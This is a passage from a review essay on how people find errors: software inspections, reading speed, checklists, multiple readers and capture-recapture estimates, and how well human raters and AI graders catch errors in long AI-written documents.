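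Much of this research goes back to 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure he had used at IBM. A team of about four people carries out an inspection in five steps:

1. **Overview.** The designer explains the work to the team.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the documents alone, along with a list of the most common errors in recent inspections and clues for spotting them.
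3. **Inspection.** The team meets, and one member paraphrases the work aloud, piece by piece, while everyone looks for errors. A moderator records and classifies each error, and nobody tries to solve it.
4. **Rework.** The author fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Later versions add a planning step at the start. In the NASA (2013) standard, the moderator first checks that the draft is ready, for example that someone has run a spell checker. Authors are not allowed to read their own work aloud at the meeting, because they tend to read what they meant instead of what they wrote.

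At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a program with 4,439 statements found 82% of the errors known six months after release. In one IBM project, inspections found about two thirds. Both results are well above the 34% average that *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives for published studies, which range from 8.5% to 92.7%.

Fagan also advised teams to stop after two hours, because they found fewer errors after that and recovered after doing something else. He gave no figures for this, though Mackworth's observers also recovered after a rest. In NASA's records, meetings longer than two hours found more defects, an average of 23.6 compared with 7.1 for shorter ones. But only 36 of the 680 meetings were longer, and they probably covered more material, so the comparison doesn't show whether detection fell during them.

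### Does slower reading find more?

Fagan recommended preparing at about 125 lines of code an hour and inspecting at 150. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises two later studies of speed, by Basili and Perricone and by Russell. The last column below multiplies the speed by the errors found per line:

| Study | Lines per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
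|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

In Russell's data, inspectors found about six errors an hour at every speed, so they found far fewer errors per line when they went faster. One explanation is that each error takes a certain amount of time to find, so a team that covers five times as much code in an hour finds about a fifth as many errors per line. The other is that errors slow the team down, because a team that has to stop, discuss and record each one will move slowly through bad code and quickly through good code. If so, telling a team to slow down would gain nothing.

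Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, dealt with part of this problem. They used two data sets, on 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record their time and defects. Each developer reviewed their own designs and code. Kemerer and Paulk could therefore measure the share of defects that a review removed, instead of the number it found per line, which depends on how many defects the program had before the review.

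Kemerer and Paulk found that slower reviews removed more defects, even after allowing for each developer's ability and other features of the process. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less removed nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which draws on the same kind of training course, gives 53% for design reviews.

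The developers chose their own speed, though, so something else may have affected both speed and results. Someone who is tired or short of time may read both fast and badly. But a developer in a hurry may also test less thoroughly, which would leave missed defects uncounted and make fast reviews look better than they were. An experiment that assigned speeds at random would show whether speed itself affects the results.

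Data from real projects are less clear. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, compared NASA inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages per hour with those that did not. Before 1995, inspections at the recommended pace found an average of 15.6 defects, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were nearly the same, at 4.4 and 4.1, though only 23 of the later inspections had kept to the recommended pace. Over the whole period, inspections at that pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work.

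Fast inspections can also succeed. The Aetna team that found 82% of the errors prepared at about 700 statements an hour and inspected at about 540. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, partly because their checklists directed them to certain parts of the code and they hurried through the rest. Inspectors with a high average speed may therefore still have spent plenty of time on the parts that mattered.

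Reading too fast almost certainly causes misses, as the results from Danish students who had to skim suggest. Slowing down from a normal pace is less certain to help by itself. When Fazio and Marsh presented stories more slowly, readers absorbed more of the false statements. Extra time probably helps when readers use it to check something, and the slow reviewers in the software studies had specific things to check.

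### From lines of code to pages of prose

A line of code holds much less text than a line of prose, so 200 lines an hour has no exact equivalent for a report. Some inspection data come from documents, however. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, John Kelly and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed 203 inspections, of which 34 were of code and the rest were of requirements, designs and test plans. An average inspection involved five people and 35 pages, took 28 hours of staff time and found 17 defects, not counting spelling and grammar. Teams found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to cover.

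JPL advised teams to cover at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. Its pages had 38 single-spaced lines, or very roughly 450 words. By contrast, the literature survey cites an optimum of about one 300-word page an hour. For a 10,000-word report, these guidelines give very different results:

| Basis | Words per minute | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One 300-word page an hour | 5 | 33 hours |
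| JPL's limit for meetings | 150 | 67 minutes |
| Looking for wrong words in single sentences (Schotter and colleagues) | 226 | 44 minutes |

The first two figures differ by a factor of 30, partly because they describe different activities. JPL's limit applies to a meeting of people who have already studied the document alone. Reading 300 words takes far less than an hour, so the slower figure only makes sense if reviewers spend most of the hour comparing the page with other documents. JPL's average is about 17 hours of staff time for 10,000 words, counting the work of all five people and every step, including the fixes.

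A checker could therefore plan the time by counting the items to check instead of the pages. Looking up 150 quantities at a minute each takes two and a half hours, whether the report has 20 pages or 60. Checkers could test whether their own pace is too fast by checking two similar chapters with planted errors at different speeds.

### Checklists and assigned perspectives

Inspectors mostly prepare alone, and researchers have compared four ways of guiding them:

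- In *ad hoc* reading, inspectors get no guidance and rely on their experience.
- In *checklist* reading, everyone gets the same list of questions, such as whether the program defines all its constants.
- In *scenario-based* reading, each inspector follows a procedure for finding one class of error, such as missing functions.
- In *perspective-based* reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will use the document and has to produce something from it. A tester writes test cases, for example, and a designer drafts a design.

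Perspective-based reading, a form of scenario-based reading, is especially suited to finding omissions because the reader has to produce something. Someone who has to write test cases for a requirement will notice that it doesn't state what the correct output is.

In 1995 Porter, Votta and Basili had computer science students inspect software requirements using scenarios, checklists or no guidance. According to Porter's summary on a University of Maryland page, inspectors with scenarios were better at finding the errors their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. Inspectors with checklists did no better than those with no guidance. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and again found an advantage for scenarios but none for checklists.

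The summary calls the replications consistent with the original findings, but one of them was not entirely so. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios helped. The result for checklists has held up better. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) also reports no difference between checklists and unguided reading in errors found, effort or false alarms, though the study was too small to establish that the two methods are equally good.

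The questions that helped readers notice more errors, as described earlier, were about particular statements, such as whether each sentence of a story contained an error. A checklist question usually applies to the whole document, so a reader can answer "yes" from a general impression. This difference may explain why checklists failed when the other questions helped. A checklist might work better if readers had to give evidence for each answer, such as the page numbers where the sample size appears.

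In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues tested the role-based method on NASA developers, who read as testers, designers or users. The developers inspected general documents and documents from their own field, using both their usual method and the new one. Wherever there was a significant difference, the assigned perspectives did better. They helped more with the general documents, and the developers may have relied on their usual habits when the material was familiar. The researchers simulated teams by combining individual readers' lists of errors, without having the teams meet.

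NASA's standard cites this study for its estimate that teams can be a third less effective when inspectors have neither a checklist nor a perspective. For example, if a team with perspectives finds 60% of the errors, a team with neither might find 40%. Since checklists alone rarely helped in the other experiments, the perspectives probably account for most of the difference.

*An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* (Laitenberger et al., 2001) provides the most relevant evidence from industry. It pools three studies of 60 professional developers who inspected code at Bosch Telecom. Teams that read from assigned perspectives found more distinct defects than teams that used checklists, and spent less effort per defect.

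Assigning perspectives can help a team find more errors even if no individual reader does. For example, half the errors in a document might concern numbers and half missing information. One reader concentrates on numbers and finds 80% of the number errors but 20% of the omissions, and the other does the reverse. Each finds half of the errors overall, but if they work independently, together they find 84% of each kind (1 − 0.2 × 0.8). Two independent readers who each found half of both kinds would together find 75%.

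For the imaginary report on a drug trial, a statistician could recalculate every percentage from the patient counts, which would expose the discrepancy between 412 and 421 patients. A pharmacist could write dosing instructions using only the report, and would find any missing dose. A third reader could write a one-page summary, citing the page that supports each claim. These roles are extrapolated from experiments on software documents. However, software requirements are mostly written in ordinary language, so they are closer to a report than code is.

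Most code review today is less formal than Fagan's inspections. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI coding agents have made human code review unnecessary, partly because reviewers find few serious errors. It cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers commented mostly on style, small improvements and the purpose of the code. It also cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deeper kind.

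These studies are a reason to doubt informal review, but not guided inspection, which found many more defects at Aetna and IBM. They also predate coding agents, so they don't show how well people review AI-written code. If developers now have more code to review in the same time, Russell's figures suggest they will find fewer errors per line, provided that faster reading caused the lower detection rates in those figures.

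### Second readers

If two readers each find 50% of the errors, and whether one finds an error has no bearing on whether the other does, both miss it 25% of the time. Together they therefore find 75%. The general formula for n readers who each find a share p is

share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so a third reader at 50% raises the total to 87.5%. At the 34% average from the literature survey, three readers would find 71%.

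Readers usually miss many of the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that any reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reader finds 50% of the errors on average. Two readers together find 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall, and a third similar reader adds only about 4.5 points. A third reader with different knowledge would help more.

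Field data on team size are hard to interpret. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes an analysis by Weller in which teams of four found between 29% and 108% more errors than teams of three. An equally good, independent fourth reader could add at most a third to the total, so the larger teams must have differed in some other way, perhaps by working more slowly or having worse code. In an experiment that randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection, the number of reviewers did not significantly affect how many defects they found.

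The readers may not need to meet. When Votta examined 50 design inspections, only about 5% of the defects were found in the meeting, where Fagan had expected most errors to emerge. Porter and his colleagues found that people failed to mention in meetings some of the errors they had found alone, and that these losses cancelled out the gains from meeting. A column in Communications of the ACM cites a survey of studies in which meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average. It seems better for two people checking a report to read it separately and each send the author their full list of errors.

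### Estimating what both readers missed

When two people read separately, the overlap between their lists also helps estimate how many errors are left. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's first use in inspections to 1992.

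Suppose that reader A finds 12 errors and reader B finds 10, including 6 of A's. B found 6 of the 12 errors that A had shown to exist, or half. If B also found half of all the errors, the 10 on B's list imply a total of 20:

total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two readers found 16 different errors between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Fagan estimated the remainder by assuming a typical detection rate, so a team that usually finds half of the errors and has found ten expects ten more. Capture-recapture instead estimates the rate from the document being inspected.

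The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of shared errors. With five shared errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. A standard formula for the uncertainty gives a range from the 16 errors already found to about 25, so between zero and about nine errors may remain.

The method also makes several assumptions:

- Both readers check the same version of the text.
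- Neither sees the other's marks.
- Every error is equally easy for a given reader to find.
- The author can tell when two marks refer to the same error.
- The lists contain no false alarms. If A's list included three more marks that were not errors, the estimate would rise from 20 to 25.

The third assumption is the least realistic. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, suppose there are 20 errors, ten of each kind. Each reader finds 10 on average, and they share about 8.2, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 100 / 8.2, or about 12, almost exactly the number they have found together. The author would conclude that nothing was left, when about eight errors remained. An error that neither reader had the knowledge to detect would not affect the estimate.

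In tests on real inspections, capture-recapture has usually underestimated the number of errors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. With four or more, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* recommends a version that allows for some errors being easier to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, suggest correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience. Two readers should therefore treat their estimate as a minimum.

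Assigned perspectives can instead make the estimate too high. The two readers who specialised in numbers and missing information would also find 10 of 20 errors each, but would share only about 3.2, so the formula would give a total of 31. Their overlap is small because they divided the work, not because many errors remain undiscovered. A team that wants both the benefit of perspectives and an estimate of the remaining errors could assign two people to each role and calculate a separate estimate for the kind of error that role is meant to find.

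## Raters judging long documents written by AI

People who rate AI output often give a whole document one score or pick the better of two, whereas inspectors write down each error they find. AI developers use these ratings to evaluate their models and, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train models to produce more of what raters prefer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable feedback can reward output that only looks good. If raters don't notice an error, their judgements don't train the model to avoid it. AI graders now do part of this work, but developers still use human judgements to train and check the graders.

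A long AI-written document differs in several ways from the texts in most of the earlier experiments:

- It has almost no misspellings to remind raters that there is something to find.
- It reads equally smoothly throughout. A model can surround a false claim with clear sentences, without the traces of confusion that human writers often leave.
- Its errors mostly concern meaning or sources. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined papers by nine AI research agents, found that unsupported numbers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run.
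- Nobody knows how many errors it contains. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI reviewers to check 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI products. They confirmed at least one error in 31% of the notes. In a sample, that share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the reviewers applied.
- The rater gives a score instead of marking errors, so nobody can count the hits and misses afterwards.

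The earlier findings suggest the predictions about these raters listed in the table. "Tested" means researchers have measured the effect in people checking AI text. "Partly tested" means the evidence comes from short texts, indirect measures or material that only resembles a long AI document.

| Earlier finding | Prediction for raters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders lose a few points at most in the first hour | An hour of rating lowers detection only slightly | Untested |
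| People report fewer targets when targets are rare | Raters who seldom meet an error let more doubtful claims pass | Untested |
| Finding one target can make people miss the next | Raters who have found one error miss more of the others | Partly tested |
| Readers' minds often wander | Raters miss errors in whole paragraphs without knowing which | Untested |
| Readers accept a wrong word that suits the scene | Raters accept a real number attached to the wrong experiment | Untested |
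| Readers miss contradictions between separate statements | Raters do worse on claims that draw on several passages | Partly tested |
| Judging each claim protects readers better than a general warning | Raters who give one score catch fewer false claims | Tested only on AI graders |
| People judge their own checking badly | Raters who miss more errors are no less confident | Partly tested |
| Screens make little difference to finding misspellings, but may matter more for meaning | Printing helps raters slightly at best | Untested |
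| A second reader finds errors the first one missed | Several raters together are more accurate than one | Tested |

### People checking AI text

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent". Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

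These drafts were short messages, so neither a long session nor distance between statements can explain the misses. The detection rate is also uncertain, because it rests on four errors and 80 chances to catch one. A doctor who noticed an error but thought it harmless would count as having missed it. The rate is similar in trials of peer review, where reviewers detect between a quarter and a third of planted errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the results give no sign that errors are harder to find in AI text than in human writing.

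Detection was higher in other clinical studies that Fox and colleagues list. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words found 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. However, a missing word is easier to detect because the sentence may no longer read correctly without it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested 162 members of the public. Each judged 15 AI answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could search the full articles. They judged 86% of the answers correctly and accepted 72%, which implies that they accepted about 26% of the wrong answers.

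People did worse on answers that summarised or combined information than on simple ones such as a location, as predicted for claims that draw on several passages. The articles were far shorter than a long report, so this was a mild test.

Jain and colleagues asked 475 online raters to judge sentences taken from answers by Google's Gemini model, using web searches if they wished. The raters were correct about 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about five raters raised this to 80.6%, which supports the prediction about combining raters. Both figures include correct verdicts on accurate sentences, so neither is a detection rate for errors.

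These raters judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking all 600 sentences of a 10,000-word report would take 24 hours. Many sentences need no checking, but someone who scores the report after an hour's reading can't have checked most of its claims this way.

*RadMatch* (2026) provides some evidence against the prediction that finding one error makes raters more likely to miss others. Four radiologists marked individual errors in radiology reports. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. These figures are compatible with the radiologists finding a roughly constant share of the errors, which would mean that finding one did not make the next much harder to find. Raters who only have to reach a verdict may still stop looking early.

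*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar result for AI reviewers. They detected a planted error 47% of the time when the worst of the other errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Every paper contained four planted errors, so this comparison can't show whether the presence of other errors affected detection. It also doesn't measure human attention.

Raters who see only the finished document may miss some errors however carefully they read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit of AI research systems with hidden flaws in their methods. Audits based on the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, in a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right about half the time. With the systems' working files, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

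### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to prefer an automated recommendation to one's own judgement, even when better information is available. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, for example when a rater accepts a false claim because the AI made it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example when a rater assumes a page is correct because an AI checker flagged nothing on it.

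*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less closely than it needs, usually because other work competes for attention. Researchers disagree about whether it is separate from automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that the two overlap and that both affect experts. In the studies they reviewed, practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

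*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A rater who checks the first ten claims in a report and finds them all correct may likewise trust the rest too readily.

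A report differs from a suggestion about a decision that the rater is already making. Fluent AI prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, but the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. Romeo and Conti cite evidence that people rely too much on automation when its output is hard to verify, which would apply to many claims in a long report.

Knowing that AI wrote a text could also make raters more suspicious. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported, and some people may count a glance at a second website as checking.

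Researchers could separate automation bias from ordinary oversight by giving two groups the same document with the same planted errors, and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. If the second group missed more errors, the difference would be due to the label. If both groups missed half of the errors, the cause would be the text or how people read.

### Four errors against one

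A simple model shows how missed errors can distort a comparison. Suppose document A has four subtle errors and document B has one. A rater reads both and notices each error with the same probability, independently of the others. They prefer the document in which they noticed fewer errors.

If that probability is 0.4, the rater misses all four errors in A 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and finds exactly one 35% of the time. They therefore notice the same number in both documents 22% of the time:

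0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.35 ≈ 0.22

The table shows the result for three probabilities. In the last column, A is better written, so the rater picks it in every tie.

| Chance of noticing each error | A looks worse | Tie | B looks worse | Rater prefers A if it is better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 42% | 50% | 8% | 58% |

At 0.15, the rater usually prefers the document with four times as many errors. A developer who trained a model on such preferences would reward style more than accuracy, even if every rater cared about accuracy.

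When raters tend to prefer the worse of two documents, adding raters can make the result worse if they vote, but helps if they combine the errors they notice. Suppose document A is the worse one and has four errors. If nine independent raters each prefer A 58% of the time, the majority prefers it 68% of the time. If the nine instead listed the errors they noticed and combined their lists, they would find about three of A's four errors on average and usually see that A was worse.

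The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Raters also object to correct statements. If the chance of noticing an error is 0.15 and each document also has a 30% chance of drawing one false alarm, B looks worse 17% of the time instead of 8%.
- The rater counts all errors equally, although one wrong dose can matter more than four wrong dates.
- Attention varies. A rater whose mind wanders through much of A may miss several of its errors together, so the finds are not independent.
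- Style may influence the score even when there is no tie, and a rater may notice an error without lowering the score.
- Errors differ in how visible they are. If B's only error is obvious and A's four are hidden, B can look worse much more often than the table suggests.

The 0.7 row is closer to the radiologists in *RadMatch*, who marked each error. Their error counts agreed with the number of planted errors about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

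### Looking back, taking breaks and seeing what matters

Unlike observers in the laboratory, raters can reread a page, search the document or look up a source. Irons and colleagues let participants do all of this within the article, yet the group with the full text still missed about a quarter of the wrong answers. They spent about 46 seconds on each answer they judged correctly, and claims in a long report may be harder to trace. Raters may also not use these options. Tabach found that judges rarely opened the full text.

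Breaks should help with tiredness and lapses, but researchers have not tested them on people rating long AI documents. They are unlikely to prevent errors that come from shallow processing, because a rested rater can still accept a plausible wrong name. Jain and colleagues' raters got better with practice. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in an earlier round and 82.7% in a later one drawn from the same pool, though the average may also have risen because weaker raters dropped out.

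Some evidence suggests that serious errors are easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Human checking can also remove most serious errors from a document. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition often puts a wrong word into a sentence, which a clinician may notice more easily than a fluent false statement.

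Medical Economics reported that most of the doctors in Biro's simulation missed critical mistakes in the drafts, which is evidence against relying on raters to catch serious errors. An error that looks small on the page can also be serious, since one extra zero can turn a safe dose into a dangerous one.

Experimenters and readers may also disagree about which errors matter. The planted errors in *RadMatch* were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. If raters overlook mainly harmless errors, their scores may be better than a count of misses suggests. Testing this would require measuring the harm from each missed error as well as counting the misses.

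### AI help in finding errors

Whether an AI assistant helps depends on what it shows the rater. Irons and colleagues gave a second group three relevant passages from each article instead of the full text, and gave a third group an explanation written by another AI model. The first two rows of the table come from the published averages. The other rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

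| | Full article | Relevant passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer judged correctly | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

People who saw AI explanations missed more than twice as many errors but were no less confident. By this calculation, they could tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the other groups, but needed much stronger evidence before rejecting an answer. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages and the false-alarm rate in the last column is close to zero.

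The explanations also made the test severe, because the researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer but instructed that AI to justify it. The AI sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An assistant told to look for faults might do less harm. The participants were not professional checkers either.

Jain and colleagues varied what their assistant showed raters, concentrating on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence in its verdict was lowest. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, raters were right 71.3% of the time without help and 79.3% when they saw search results and quoted evidence but no verdict. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did about as well with this evidence (64.0%) as without help (61.5%). Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when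 it was wrong.

The most accurate system had people judge the uncertain sentences using this evidence and let the AI judge the rest. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. With more practice, raters no longer benefited from seeing evidence, and seeing verdicts with reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

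Making people think before they accept AI output may also help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people checking AI plans and drafts. People prompted about the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those given a "what if" prompt accepted the most. That difference was modest, and no other difference between groups on this measure was significant. The experts in *EduPanel* seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right (17%) or wrong (21%), which suggests that forming a judgement first gives some protection.

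AI systems can also look for errors by themselves, but their results don't show how well human readers would do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored higher by flagging more passages.

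Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested an error checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It found 60% of 90 errors planted in AI research papers, and when people checked 316 of its objections to published papers, 263 were right. A reader checking such a list would spend most of their time on real errors but would still have to look for the ones it missed.

Adding more AI graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. AI reviewers can also introduce errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who examined AI reviews of papers reported a few that misquoted the paper or missed its supplementary material.

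Omissions seem especially hard to catch. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Fox and colleagues compared the scores AI graders gave to clinical notes with and without a planted error. The graders distinguished the two well when the error added or altered facts (0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing), but poorly when it left facts out (0.50 to 0.63).

Some of this weakness comes from asking for an overall judgment. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted medical errors into AI answers and found that AI graders using a list of criteria often left the score unchanged. In their example, a hundredfold error in a dose made no noticeable difference to the score. The criteria worked best when they required checking a specific fact.

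Fox and colleagues got better results by having an AI list the facts in the consultation and then check each one against the note. Two versions of this method detected 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 3% and 6% of the sound notes. On real notes from the commercial products, they detected 52% and 85%, but false alarms rose to 22% and 44%. The method also needs a transcript, which a general report does not have.
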